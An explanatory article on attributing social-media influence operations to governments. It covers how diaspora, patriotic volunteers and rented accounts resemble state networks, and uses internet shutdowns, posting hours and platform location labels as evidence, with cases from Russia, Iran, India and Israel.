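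An operator whose accounts post about many unrelated topics usually has many customers, but topics that look unrelated may all matter to one government. The ChatGPT users behind the data centre posts also tried to generate insults about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. It is hard to think of an advertiser who would care about both American electricity prices and Li, but the Chinese government plausibly would. It would also help to know what the other 199,800 accounts posted. If they advertised casinos, the 200 would look like one customer's order among many, but a government client would be much more likely if they attacked dissidents.

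Working for rival clients is good evidence that a firm is motivated by profit, but posting on both sides of an argument is not. According to DiResta, state operators often post on both sides, since they don't need to make a profit and may think any effect is worthwhile. Commercial operators can be completely one-sided, as the Macedonian teenagers became once they found which side made money.

Timing is the easiest sign to misread because events that matter to a government also attract ordinary users and spammers. OpenAI described a second Chinese network that attacked American tariffs, and linked it to accounts spreading false claims about OpenAI. It noted that the campaign against the company came as President Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and after a Communist Party meeting that made AI a priority. The timing fits a government's interests, but the operators' requests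 to ChatGPT for content that would benefit China are stronger evidence.

For the 2022 spam, the choice of target is more useful evidence than the timing. A government that wanted to bury the protests would have flooded the protest hashtags, but the Observatory found only 48,603 tweets that used them between 22 November and 1 December. At the rates on Xu's price list, 200 bots could have posted that many in under two days for less than $100. Instead, the spammers kept advertising under the names of cities in China and abroad. However, the Observatory searched for the protest hashtags on 16 December, and Twitter may have deleted some spam from them by then.

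## Diasporas, patriotic volunteers and other real people mistaken for state accounts

Many accounts that join an argument between two countries belong to people who care who wins, such as emigrants with family on one side, nationalists, party activists, and foreigners who dislike one of the governments. These people post without pay, often a great deal, and their accounts can look very much like bots.

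### Why committed people look like bots

Emigrants post in the same language from several countries. If India and Pakistan exchange fire, people in Leeds, Toronto and Dubai will argue about it in Hindi and Urdu the same day, and on a map their posts can look like a single campaign with accounts in four or five countries.

Activists repeat slogans because campaigns depend on repetition. Before Russia's 2018 presidential election, accounts linked to the ruling party, United Russia, started a choreographed campaign with the hashtag #RussiaNeedsPutin. Critics then took it over, and by the time the BBC reported on it, supporters and critics together had posted it almost 7,000 times on Twitter. Volunteers use the same method. DFRLab's *Putin's Online Cheerleaders* describes a small group of self-declared Russian "patriots" who launched a hashtag for President Putin's birthday. Bots amplified it,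 so a detector would have found automation in a campaign that real enthusiasts had started.

Some sympathisers have no obvious tie to the country they support. The BBC's *Putin's mysterious Facebook 'superfans' on a mission* quotes an Armenian journalist, Hasmik, who helps run six pro-Putin groups and says nobody pays her. A paid operator would say the same, but her claim is plausible.

A crisis also brings in new accounts. People opened about 13,500 Twitter accounts on 23 February 2022 and more than 38,000 the next day, when Russia invaded Ukraine, according to *Russia invaded Ukraine on Twitter too*, an article on the Latvian news site nra.lv. OSoMe (2022), a paper from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, examined new accounts from that first week on the assumption that they were more likely to be fake, but allowed that genuine users may have joined to discuss the war. It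 also found a suspiciously dense cluster of near-identical tweets asking the West for a no-fly zone. The Latvian article describes the Ukrainian campaign for a no-fly zone as mainly the work of real people. Both descriptions could be right, because supporters paste appeals when their friends ask them to.

A real person's account can closely resemble a state account. Senthil Kumar, an Indian aeronautical engineer, had a Twitter account that was created in February 2022, had no followers and began by retweeting pro-Russian messages on 2 March. BBC's *Ukraine war* traced him through his profile picture. He said he had forgotten the password to his old account, looked at what was trending and retweeted it because Russia had supported India in the past.

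### What each group predicts

Separating these people from a paid network requires more than one trait. The table sets out what one would expect from each group's circumstances.

| Group | Language | Posting hours | Account age | Posts outside the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emigrants | The home language, often mixed with the local one | Free time in the country where they live | Mostly years old | Life abroad and news from home |
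| Patriotic volunteers | The home language, with some English for foreigners | Free time in the home country | Mixed, with some opened in the crisis | Earlier nationalist causes |
| Party activists | The home language | Bursts when the party starts a campaign | Mixed, with some opened before elections | Domestic politics and candidates |
| Foreign sympathisers | Their own language or English | Free time in their own country | Mixed, with some opened in the crisis | Local politics and local grievances |
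| Paid network | Whatever the client needs, sometimes with a sudden switch | Office shifts, or all day and night | Batches opened together, or old accounts bought in | Other clients' subjects, or nothing |

Posting hours can help distinguish real emigrants from centrally run accounts, because evening falls at different times in different countries. In winter, eight in the evening is 14:30 UTC (the world's reference time) in Mumbai, 20:00 UTC in London and 01:00 UTC in Toronto. Accounts that claim to belong to Indians in those cities should peak at three different times. If they all peak at 08:00 UTC, one office may be running them. A missile strike would also make everyone post at once, so the comparison should use posts from ordinary days.

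An account's activity outside the dispute takes more work to fake. An emigrant's account usually has years of complaints about landlords, football and visa queues. But a paid network may rent or steal such accounts, and newer networks can use language models to invent the small talk.

### Do bots target language diasporas?

In their worldwide inventory, Ng and Carley say that bots target "language diasporas across countries". Their evidence is that, on average, at least 80% of the bots affiliated with a country write in its dominant language.

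That figure covers bots that address a country's majority, not its diasporas. Turkish speakers in Germany are a language diaspora because most people around them speak German. A bot that claims to be in Germany and writes in German addresses the majority, while a bot aimed at the Turkish speakers would fall into the remaining 20% or less. The paper's introduction also distinguishes bots that support a country's native speakers from bots that support immigrant communities.

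In nine places, fewer than 80% of the bots used the dominant language, but these exceptions are not enough to support the claim. Some bots in the United States used Spanish or Chinese, which could reflect emigrants, but English heads the lists for Russia, China and Mali, where it more plausibly serves an international audience. Thai appears in Antarctica, which has no Thai community. Tagalog appears in Mali, perhaps because the program that matched profile text to place names mistook the Tagalog word "mali", meaning "wrong", for the country.

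Ng and Carley also found that the countries bots claimed to be in shifted during 2021 while their languages stayed steady, and they infer that the bots consistently target the same readers. Those readers could be a language community spread over many countries or, equally, the ordinary population of each country in turn.

A proper test would compare bots with humans. Suppose 3% of the human accounts that give Germany as their location write in Turkish. If 3% of the bots there do too, the bots match the human accounts. If 15% do, somebody is probably addressing Turkish speakers in Germany, but that could as easily be a newspaper, a political party or a travel agent as a government.

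### #IStandWithPutin

On 2 and 3 March 2022 the hashtags #IStandWithPutin and #IStandWithRussia trended in India, Pakistan, South Africa and Nigeria. Geissler and colleagues later found their high bot share for India in posts with these hashtags. Several teams studied who was posting and found a mix of automated accounts, rented accounts and sincere supporters.

DFRLab's *IStandWithPutin hashtag trends amid dubious amplification efforts* (2022) offers evidence of automation. By the morning of 4 March, 106,663 accounts had mentioned the phrase 300,555 times, and nearly 80% of the mentions were retweets. The pro-Russian accounts with the most retweets had suspiciously few followers. One set of accounts amplified the popular posts of 2 March in sharp bursts, and a largely separate set did the same for those of 3 March. DFRLab concluded that suspicious networks had pushed the phrase onto the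 trending list, where people who agreed with it started using it.

For *#IStandWithPutin versus #IStandWithUkraine*, a University of Adelaide study, Smart, Watt and colleagues (2022) collected 5.2 million tweets with hashtags supporting either side of the war. About 90% of the accounts leaned towards Ukraine and 6.8% towards Russia. Botometer gave the pro-Russian accounts an average automation probability of 0.42 and the pro-Ukrainian accounts 0.43. Because these scores are nearly equal, treating the pro-Russian score as a sign of Moscow's involvement would mean treating the pro-Ukrainian score as a sign of Kyiv's.

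On 2 March, the average overall score of active pro-Russian accounts rose from 0.535 to 0.593, while that of pro-Ukrainian accounts fell from 0.585 to 0.562. Smart and colleagues take this as evidence that bots made the pro-Russian hashtags trend, and think Russian authorities probably used them. But a rush of newcomers like Kumar would also raise the average, since Botometer tends to give high scores to people who have posted little. The timing is weak evidence too, because Smart and colleagues connect the spike with Russia's capture of Kherson, while other researchers connect it with the UN vote on the same day.

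The most detailed look at the accounts themselves is CASM Technology's *#IStandWithRussia #IStandWithPutin*. CASM, a British firm that studies online manipulation, found 128,597 users of the hashtags and kept the 9,907 who had used them in at least five of their latest 200 tweets. It grouped these by the similarity of everything they had posted, and three analysts then read a sample of 100 accounts from each large group. Five of the groups are below. (The BJP is India's ruling party.)

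| Group | Accounts | Median followers | Retweets per original tweet | Distinctive behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual spam | 1,128 | 7 | 3.89 | 28% opened in 2022, with peaks on the days of the invasion and the UN vote |
| Hindi and English, pro-BJP | 566 | 79 | 4.54 | Shared party material before and after |
| English-language Indian | 1,314 | 18 | 4.45 | Shared pro-BJP messages in English |
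| Tamil, anti-BJP | 228 | 62 | 4.15 | Shared Tamil politics and cricket |
| Mainly South African | 1,010 | 241 | 0.50 | Posted selfies, family pictures and local rallies |

The spam group is consistent with a network that somebody built for this campaign. CASM suspects that the pro-BJP and English-language Indian groups include accounts for hire, partly because nearly all of them posted about a film, *The Kashmir Files*, a week or so later. But the film was political and BJP leaders promoted it, so sincere supporters would have posted about it too. Better evidence comes from Timothy Graham, an Australian researcher, who found that many accounts pushing the hashtag openly advertised a service for making topics trend (ADM+S's *Twitter is being manipulated with pro-Russia messaging*). Those accounts were in the trade described earlier, but their adverts don't show who the client was.

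The accounts in the Tamil group opposed the BJP and had almost no links to the other groups, yet for two days they shared the same English-language memes as the pro-BJP accounts. Carl Miller, CASM's co-founder, told the journalist Tushar Dhara that such a switch is a sign of inauthenticity. He also said that sympathy for Russia in India cuts across the political spectrum, and a trending list shows the same memes to everyone. The switch therefore suggests that the accounts were hired, but it would be stronger evidence if supporting Russia had been a BJP cause.

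Real people with large followings also spread pro-Russian messages. Miller and Reffin (2022), in *#IstandwithRussia*, traced that hashtag from 116 tweets by obscure accounts in the days leading up to the invasion of Ukraine. It began to spread on 26 February, when an account in the name of Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla, daughter of the former South African president Jacob Zuma, used it. That account posted nine of the 20 most-shared messages in the next five days. On 1 March the Kenyan blogger Robert Alai tweeted the hashtag to 1.7 million followers. Miller and Reffin could not say whether Zuma-Sambudla's part was planned, and they offer no evidence that anyone paid her or Alai.

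The South African group looks mostly sincere. Its members wrote two original tweets for every retweet, and fewer than 40% of their tweets on their busiest day used CASM's list of words about the war. Smart and colleagues' results also suggest a role for real people. They measured influence by how well each group's tweets predicted the wording of other groups' later tweets, and found that the pro-Russian accounts Botometer did not classify as bots had the most. Some of those accounts may have been automated too.

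CASM's cut-off of five tweets left out 92% of the people who had used the hashtags, which would exclude most casual supporters. Other data lost the opposite kind of account when Twitter stepped in on 4 March. Miller and Reffin estimate that only 26,000 of the first 80,000 tweets remained afterwards.

None of this settles whether Russia was the sponsor. CASM notes that the cluster of Indian accounts may only reflect what sellers had in stock. It still thinks someone was probably targeting Asian and African countries, because the most-shared post recalled Russia's support for India in UN votes, and because a buyer who wants a topic to trend in India needs Indian accounts, since Twitter's trends are regional. Twitter told the BBC that it had suspended hundreds of the accounts but had found no evidence of widespread coordination. Miller told Dhara that he had no proof of Russian control and that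 data science could never provide it.

### Hamilton 68

In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group at the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched a public web page called Hamilton 68. It showed the hashtags, topics and links that about 600 Twitter accounts "linked to Russian influence" were posting. Reporters often called the accounts Russian bots.

According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, the researchers began with three networks: openly pro-Russian users, users who had spread disinformation in step with the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and bots that boosted such accounts. They then scored thousands of accounts by how closely they interacted with each network and kept the most relevant. The document states that some accounts probably belonged to Russian government operations, others to "patriotic"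 users with little or no connection to the government, and others to people who might not know they were part of a pro-Russian network.

The researchers kept the list secret, arguing that publishing it would make the accounts change their behaviour and might lead to someone being wrongly accused. They estimated that at least 98% of the entries were correct, which would leave at most 12 mistakes. But they counted an entry as correct if the account was relevant to the network, so an American who constantly shared RT articles out of conviction would qualify.

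In October 2017, Twitter's head of trust and safety, Yoel Roth, reconstructed the list from the dashboard's requests for data. Matt Taibbi published the staff's emails in January 2023 in *Move Over, Jayson Blair* (Racket News). Of the 644 accounts, 36 (5.6%) had registered in Russia, and many of those had ties to RT. About 86% of the 644 were English-language. Between a fifth and a third were spammy or nearly inactive, and most of the rest belonged to real people, largely in the United States, Canada and Britain. Twitter's staff called the accounts "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". The people Taibbi contacted included a Chicago lawyer who had written a book on the US Constitution and a 73-year-old who winters in Florida.

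Registration data would miss a Russian who posed as an American through a foreign connection, so 36 is a minimum for the number of Russian accounts. Twitter also had a reason to play down Russian activity on its service. Taibbi noted in *Move Over, Jayson Blair* (2023), the Twitter thread that accompanied the article, that a third party had searched the company's records and may have left material out. But the list's makers do not dispute that it included ordinary Americans.

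The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied in its *Fact Sheet* that it had never claimed otherwise. The *Fact Sheet* cites the original methodology and an earlier clarification that some accounts were bots, some were trolls and some were real users, with many outside Russia. It says that the accounts linked to RT more than to any other site in tweets about Syria and Ukraine, and that the top hashtags on most days concerned Russia, Ukraine or Syria. It also says the team did not individually review all the accounts, which is hard to reconcile with the 2017 statement that they had manually reviewed the final list.

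The project's published method disclosed that the list included real sympathisers, which contradicts Taibbi's claim that it was a scam. The list's flaw is that selecting accounts for sharing a state's messages cannot separate agents from sympathisers, because both share them. If most of the sympathisers were also Trump supporters, as Roth's emails suggest, a popular conservative hashtag could rise on the dashboard without any Russian involvement.

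In early 2018, Republicans used the hashtag #ReleaseTheMemo to demand the publication of a memo on surveillance of the Trump campaign. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, which ran the Hamilton 68 dashboard, notes that accounts Twitter later tied to foreign operations mentioned the hashtag more than 5,000 times. But its own analysis at the time found that Russian-linked accounts made up a very small percentage of the hashtag's use. Both sides of the dispute over the hashtag could therefore have a point, since state accounts did use it, but nearly everyone else who used it was sincere. The Alliance closed the dashboard in December 2018 and moved to tracking openly state-run accounts.

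### A state operation posing as the opposition

Governments can also imitate sincere users, so allowing for such users risks mistaking state accounts for real people. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, describes PRISONBREAK, a network of 53 X accounts that posed as Iranians and urged their supposed compatriots to overthrow the Islamic Republic.

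On 23 June 2025, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, Israeli aircraft bombed Tehran's Evin Prison, where Iran holds political prisoners. At 12:05 local time, 48 minutes after the first strike and 13 minutes before the last, one of the network's accounts posted a video of the prison entrance exploding. News outlets republished it before BBC Persian flagged it as fabricated. Half an hour after the post, the network began urging people to go to the prison and free the inmates.

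Almost none of the table's predictions for real dissidents or emigrants fit these accounts:

- Nearly all of them dated from 2023, but 99.5% of their posts came after January 2025, and the few earlier ones were all reposts.
- At least 75% of the posts came from X's website, although most people use the phone app.
- About half the accounts had registered with the same unusual email domain.
- Activity rose from 06:00 UTC and fell after 15:00.

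Those hours run from 23:00 to 08:00 in Los Angeles, home to a large Iranian community, so a group of emigrants there would have had to post all night. They fit office hours in Israel, but also in Tehran or Moscow. Counting posts by weekday might narrow the choice, since Saturday is a day off in Israel and has traditionally been a working day in Iran.

Fittarelli and colleagues are confident that the network was coordinated and fake, but say they cannot conclusively attribute it. They compared three explanations by checking which evidence contradicted each. They judged an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ("high"), gave American involvement a "medium-high" likelihood, and considered another government unlikely. Two rival explanations cannot both be more likely than not, so the labels are best read as a ranking.

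The strongest evidence that Israel was behind the network is the timing of the video, which suggests that its makers knew about the air strike in advance. Someone who knows a strike is coming can much more easily produce a convincing fake while it is still going on. The researchers concede that a professional team might have managed it without notice, and 48 minutes could be enough to make an AI-generated video. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted the clip, but this is weaker evidence because international news outlets also took it for real. The network also promoted an openly pro-Israeli account that used an AI-generated presenter and posted its own video of the burning prison four minutes after the first.

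All three explanations involve a government. They leave out a well-funded exile group, which would also want to overthrow the regime. If the video's makers knew about the explosions in advance, an exile group is less likely, unless Israel had told it, and then a state would still have been involved. But if the video was made quickly after the first explosions, an exile group becomes a serious possibility.

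Analysts would have learned little about this operation from a bot map, because the accounts gave no identifying information in their profiles and people at workstations seem to have run them. A list built the way Hamilton 68 was built would have done harm. The network took protest videos that seemingly unrelated accounts had already posted, cropped some of them and presented them as its own. It also posted its messages in X communities with thousands of members who opposed the regime. An analyst who collected everyone sharing the same material would probably have labelled many real Iranians part of an Israeli influence network.

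## Internet shutdowns as a test of where accounts are run

The posting hours of the PRISONBREAK accounts left several countries possible, but an internet shutdown can point to a single one. If an account that claims to be in Dundee stops posting when Iran loses its connection to the rest of the world, and starts again when the connection comes back, somebody is probably running it from Iran. A VPN can hide the operator's location, but it doesn't work without an internet connection.

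When an account goes silent during a shutdown in Iran, that shows where the connection it depends on is, but not necessarily where its operator is. A freelancer in Karachi who posts through a control panel on a server in Tehran would go silent too, while someone in Tehran who had loaded a month of posts into a foreign scheduling service would not. But few people outside Iran have a reason to route their work through it, so the connection and the operator will usually be in the same place.

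### What a proper test requires

People stop posting for all sorts of reasons. Suppose 20,000 accounts regularly argue about Scottish independence, and 3% of them happen to go quiet in any given fortnight. Then 600 will be quiet during an Iranian shutdown even if none of them has anything to do with Iran, and anyone who goes looking for silent accounts afterwards will find hundreds. A proper test therefore has four parts:

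1. The researcher chooses the accounts beforehand, and afterwards reports how many of them stopped and how many carried on.
2. Other accounts serve as a comparison. Genuine Scottish campaigners show whether the whole debate went quiet that week, and ordinary users in Iran show how complete the outage was. Iranian emigrants are useful too, because a war at home might also distract them from Scottish politics, but their connections still work.
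3. The researcher measures how much the accounts' activity normally varies from week to week, so that an ordinary lull does not count as a collapse.
4. The accounts return when the service does.

The accounts' return matters because a platform can also silence many accounts at once by suspending them. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* that Europol, the EU's police agency, took down thousands of accounts linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an elite military force, between February and April 2026. Most of Iran was offline for much of that time, so an analyst who saw these accounts vanish could easily have attributed it to the shutdown.

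### The Scottish personas

The best-known use of this reasoning concerns accounts that posed as supporters of Scottish independence. In *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?*, a Clemson University report, Linvill and Warren (2024) described more than 80 X accounts that had posted about 250,000 times since late 2021. All of them claimed to be British, and 90% claimed to be women. Nearly all the profile pictures seem to have come from real people's photographs. The accounts backed independence, attacked Conservative politicians and, from October 2023, condemned Israel's war in Gaza. They gained nearly 250,000 followers and over a million reposts, many of them from genuine British users.

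Linvill told PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, that such campaigns create their accounts "by hand". So a bot detector might have missed many of them, and a map of claimed locations would have shown them all in the United Kingdom.

The report estimates the network's share of the debate from posts between January and March 2024 that contained "Scotland" or "Scottish" together with "independent" or "independence". The network's posts and reposts made up at least 4% of the just over 520,000 found, or roughly 21,000 (230 a day). Linvill and Warren think the true share was higher, because 39% of the network's posts included an image and many of these had little or no text for a keyword search to find. Only 80 accounts produced the network's posts, so the 4% is a share of posts, not of people.

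To be listed, an account had to post about Scottish independence, date from 2021 or later, and have a persona that the researchers could not match to a real person. It also had to share several images or videos that originated in the campaign, and belong to a group of at least four accounts whose timing and posting software were too similar to be a coincidence. The list leaves out accounts that never mentioned Scotland, so it can't show how much the operators cared about Scotland compared with other subjects.

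### The evidence for the Revolutionary Guards

Linvill and Warren judged that the network was run "by or on behalf of" the IRGC, wording that allows for a contractor. Their main evidence, in the report's Appendix A, is the path one story took.

In August 2024 Microsoft named three fake news sites that it said Iran had set up to target American voters. The three shared an IP address with several other sites, including notourwar.com, which used the same version of WordPress and the same set of plug-ins. On 16 November 2023 notourwar.com published an apparently invented story about American whistleblowers at the Souda Bay naval base in Crete. The researchers could not find an earlier copy of the story.

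Three days later the Scottish personas began to spread the article, with hashtags that nobody outside the network used. At least 35 of them posted about it, 238 times in all. On 20 November a second group of accounts linked to it in comments written in Persian. The same day IUVM Press, which calls itself an independent news agency, published the text word for word. In 2020 the US Justice Department had seized ten web domains associated with IUVM and said that the IRGC used them.

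The order of events makes this persuasive. The personas started a day before IUVM, so they can't have picked the story up there. They could have read it on notourwar.com, but it seems unlikely that dozens of supposed Scots would all have found an obscure website within days when hardly anyone else on X did. The argument still depends on Microsoft being right about the first three sites and the Justice Department being right about IUVM. The shared address is weaker evidence, because unrelated websites often share a server, although the matching software makes coincidence less likely. Fewer than half the accounts spread the story, and the rest are connected to it only through their similar behaviour.

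Appendix A also cites an odd phrase, "Olympics with the taste of blood". It appeared on a site affiliated with IUVM just before accounts across the network used it against Israeli athletes in the summer of 2024, and the researchers found it on no other website. This is good evidence of a connection, but a sympathiser who read the site could have copied the phrase.

The final argument is that the posts suited Iran's aims. They did, but they would also have suited a left-wing Scottish nationalist who was angry about Gaza, so their content does little to show which of the two wrote them.

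### The silence of June 2025

If Linvill and Warren were right that the accounts were run from Iran, most of the accounts should have stopped posting when the country lost its internet connection. The shutdown came nine months after their list became public.

Israel began bombing Iran on the night of 12 to 13 June 2025. UK Defence Journal's *Dozens of pro indy accounts go dark after Israeli strikes* reported that dozens of pro-independence accounts had stopped abruptly on 12 June. According to an editor's note, these were a subset of the accounts on the Clemson list, so someone other than the Journal had chosen them long before the strikes. Accounts on that list had averaged about 3,100 posts each in under three years, or around three a day, so a two-week pause would be very unusual.

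The report does not give the number of listed accounts that were still active on 11 June or the number that carried on afterwards. If 40 of 45 active accounts stopped, the result is striking, but if only 24 of 80 stopped, the other 56 need explaining. The article also mentions dozens of other accounts with similar profiles that went quiet within the same 24 hours. These are weaker evidence because the article does not show that anyone had singled them out beforehand or compare them with genuine campaigners.

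The dates don't match perfectly either. By the journal's account, Iranian connectivity fell below 5% of normal by 14 June, a day or two after the accounts stopped. UK Defence Journal's *Fiona and Iran’s role in the Scottish independence debate* dates the blackout from 13 to 25 June, but says an account called "fiona" was silent for 16 days from 13 June, until about 29 June. Perhaps the operators left their office when the bombs fell and needed a few days to get back to work. That would still place them in Iran, but it would mean the war silenced them rather than the loss of internet access.

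### How 1,300 fake profiles became 1,300 silent ones

A much larger number soon replaced the "dozens". Cyabra's *The Bot Network Collapse That Exposed Iran’s Influence Operation* classed 26% of the profiles discussing Scottish independence on X in May and June 2025 as fake. According to Holyrood's *Iranian bots behind thousands of Scottish independence posts*, the company had examined more than 5,000 users, so it appears to have labelled about 1,300 profiles fake (26% of 5,000).

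Cyabra said that "hundreds" of the fake accounts went dark for 16 days. Holyrood wrote that "a number of" them stopped. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that no trace remained of any of the 1,300. In early 2026, Emily Thornberry, who chairs the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing that 1,300 bot accounts had gone dark when Iran's internet went down "for the second time", as West reported in the UK Defence Journal. The 1,300 figure was originally the number of profiles Cyabra had labelled fake in the summer of 2025, but it was now being used as the number of bots that fell silent in January 2026.

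Even the silence of "hundreds" of profiles may mean little. Cyabra reports that its 1,300 fake profiles produced more than 3,000 posts in six weeks, which is about 2.3 posts each, or 0.9 in an average period of 16 days. If the posts came at random times, about 40% of the profiles, or some 540 accounts, would have posted nothing in any given 16 days even without a shutdown. The 3,000 may include only posts about Scotland and Brexit, in which case the profiles posted more often than this and a long silence would be stronger evidence. Cyabra could settle the point by publishing how many of its profiles usually go 16 days without posting.

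The difference matters because some of the other profiles among the 1,300 may belong to real Scots whom Cyabra mislabelled. The New Arab's *UK says pro-indy Scotland X accounts went silent as Iran cut net* (2026) reports that Angus Robertson, a Scottish government minister, had objected to attempts to "smear" independence supporters with stories about Iranian bots.

### X's label and the second silence

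The UK Defence Journal had been following a handful of the accounts, all of which stopped posting in June and returned after the blackout. When X introduced its location label in November 2025, the journal checked the accounts and reported that they all used the Iranian app store and connected through VPN servers in the Netherlands.

The journal called this proof that the operators were in Iran. It would not be proof on its own, because an Iranian who had moved to Rotterdam and kept an old app store account could show the same two signs. But someone in Rotterdam would not have lost internet access in June. The label and the accounts' silence during the shutdown come from different sources and have different innocent explanations, so together they are much stronger evidence than either alone.

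A second test came within two months, when the Iranian authorities cut off the country's internet late on Thursday 8 January 2026, during widespread unrest. In the previous days, the accounts had posted about invented emergencies, including a crowd besieging a "Governor General" whom London had supposedly imposed on Scotland. UK Defence Journal reported that they stopped posting as the shutdown took effect. The last message from one of them, "jake", included the date "January 8th, 2026". The New Arab cites a report in *The Times* that dozens of accounts went silent. According to The Jerusalem Post, Cyabra found that the silent accounts were the same ones that had gone silent in June.

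This was a better test than the first because the journal had identified its sample and published its suspicions months earlier. It still lacked comparison accounts and a full count. The sample was also small, but if one team runs all the accounts, 40 silent accounts are barely more informative than four. The second shutdown adds more evidence than extra accounts would.

Suppose the accounts belonged to one person in Scotland who took a single two-week break each year. The chance that the break would begin within a day of a particular shutdown is 3 in 365, or about 1 in 120. The chance of this happening in two separate years is about 1 in 15,000, so coincidence is a very poor explanation for both silences. News from Iran could still have caused them, for example if the operator was an emigrant too upset to post, but such a person would be more likely to post about Iran than to stop posting.

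### The strikes on Yandex

In October 2026 many people used the same reasoning with much worse evidence. Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian company that runs a search engine, taxis and payment services. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* dates the attacks to 7–11 October. X users soon claimed that Russian bots had disappeared from discussions among supporters of Donald Trump, of the British party Reform UK and of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right German party. Six of the most popular posts drew 6.3 million views in total.

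The claim reached senior politicians. Allnutt (2026), in *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*, quotes Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy as saying that it had become easier to breathe on social media because "there were fewer bots". Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted a chart in which activity around the AfD fell by 30% and then by 56%. The chart had no platform or source listed.

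The chart that people cited most often was genuine. It came from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, and showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. But most of that traffic came from the crawler that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, and it stopped because Yandex's computers had stopped. People confused two meanings of "bot" and mistook a chart of crawlers for one of social media accounts. In one version, with 674,000 views, somebody had added the Reform UK logo, though the chart contained no data on the party.

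Graphika then counted actual posts. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in its AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. The communities had not lost their most prolific accounts either. Graphika saw the clearest declines in Russian-speaking communities, whose members are more likely to depend on Yandex.

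These numbers rule out the collapse that the viral posts described, but not a smaller loss. The later Sunday had 1,675 fewer posts than the earlier one. A hidden network as prominent as the Scottish personas, with 4% of the discussion, would have contributed about 1,680 posts on the earlier Sunday. The complete shutdown of such a network could explain the drop, but so could an ordinary week with slightly fewer posts.

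A researcher has to follow accounts already linked to Russia, instead of a whole community, to detect a loss of that size. LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, did this and found that Russia-linked networks kept to their usual weekly pattern after the drone strikes (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). One network that had earlier spread imitations of the German newspaper *Die Welt* was now promoting a fake copy of Ukrinform, the Ukrainian state news agency.

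The reasoning was weak even before anyone counted, because Yandex lost three data centres but Russia still had internet access. Only operators who kept accounts or software on Yandex's cloud service would have had to stop posting to X, so continued posting does little to show that an account is run from outside Russia. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, published by the German research centre CeMAS, also finds the viral charts misleading but allows that the attack could still affect the networks.

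DiResta (2026) notes in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that much of the apparent confirmation came from people's impressions that social media had become more pleasant. Access to platform data has also shrunk, which makes such impressions harder to check. Researchers could apply the same test to the other side. Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres disrupted internet and mobile services across Ukraine in September, so they could check whether any supposedly German or American accounts that support Kyiv went quiet then.

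### Locating an account without identifying a government

Even if a shutdown shows beyond reasonable doubt that an account is run from Iran, it doesn't show that the government runs it. Ordinary Iranians lose their connections too, so a student who enjoys provoking the British, a marketing firm in Isfahan and an IRGC office would all go offline on the same night. If anything, the IRGC office is the most likely of the three to stay online, because the state decides whom to disconnect. The invented figures below show what follows from this.

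| Who runs the account | Chance that it goes silent | Chance that it keeps posting |
|---|---|---|
| A private person in Iran | 95% | 5% |
| A government office in Iran, perhaps with its own line | 70% | 30% |
| Anyone outside Iran | 5% | 95% |

Silence during a shutdown is 19 times as likely for a private person in Iran as for somebody outside the country, so it is strong evidence that an account is run from Iran. But the probability of silence is 0.70 for a government office and 0.95 for a private person in Iran, a likelihood ratio of 0.74. On these figures, silence slightly lowers the odds that a government office ran the accounts rather than a private person in Iran. The case against the IRGC therefore depends on the Souda Bay story and IUVM, and the two silences support it only as evidence that the accounts were not Scottish.

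Posting through a shutdown has the opposite effect, because a government office in Iran is six times as likely to do it as a private person there. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and a blackout began that lasted until 26 May. *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) describes it as an 88-day shutdown that the state imposed and then lifted gradually.

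*From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026), which Clemson released on 11 March, describes a new network that it ties to the IRGC. The Jerusalem Post counts 61 accounts in the network: 47 on X, nine on Instagram and five on Bluesky. The report's summary gives "at least 62". Some accounts claimed to be in Scotland, England or Ireland. Others wrote in Spanish and posed as women from Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile. Within 24 hours of the first strikes, accounts in the network were posting Iranian propaganda about the war. The Instagram and Bluesky accounts followed in early March.

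They were therefore posting during the blackout, at least in its first 12 days. If the operators were in Iran, they had internet access that most of the population lacked, and the government that imposed the blackout is the obvious provider. Such access would be better evidence of state involvement than either of the earlier silences.

On the invented figures, an account that keeps posting during a shutdown is about three times as likely to be outside the country as in a government office there, so placing these accounts in Iran requires separate evidence. Instagram's data placed eight of the nine accounts in Iran. On X, five accounts used the Iranian Android app and ten the "West Asia" one, which leaves 32 of the 47 with neither. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that one account claiming to be British had copied a post and inserted a Persian character at the start of a hashtag, probably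 because somebody was switching between keyboards. This evidence suggests Iranian operators, but a platform's location data can be out of date, and a Persian keyboard can be used anywhere. A team that had moved abroad before the war, or a satellite connection inside Iran, would explain the evidence almost as well as a privileged line.

Iran had people abroad who could post for it. ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran’s Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) counted more than 42,600 posts from 98 embassy and consulate accounts between 28 February and 10 May, over four times the pre-war rate. The missions in South Africa and Japan were the most active. Staff there could use local connections, so they did not need special internet access inside Iran to post during the blackout.

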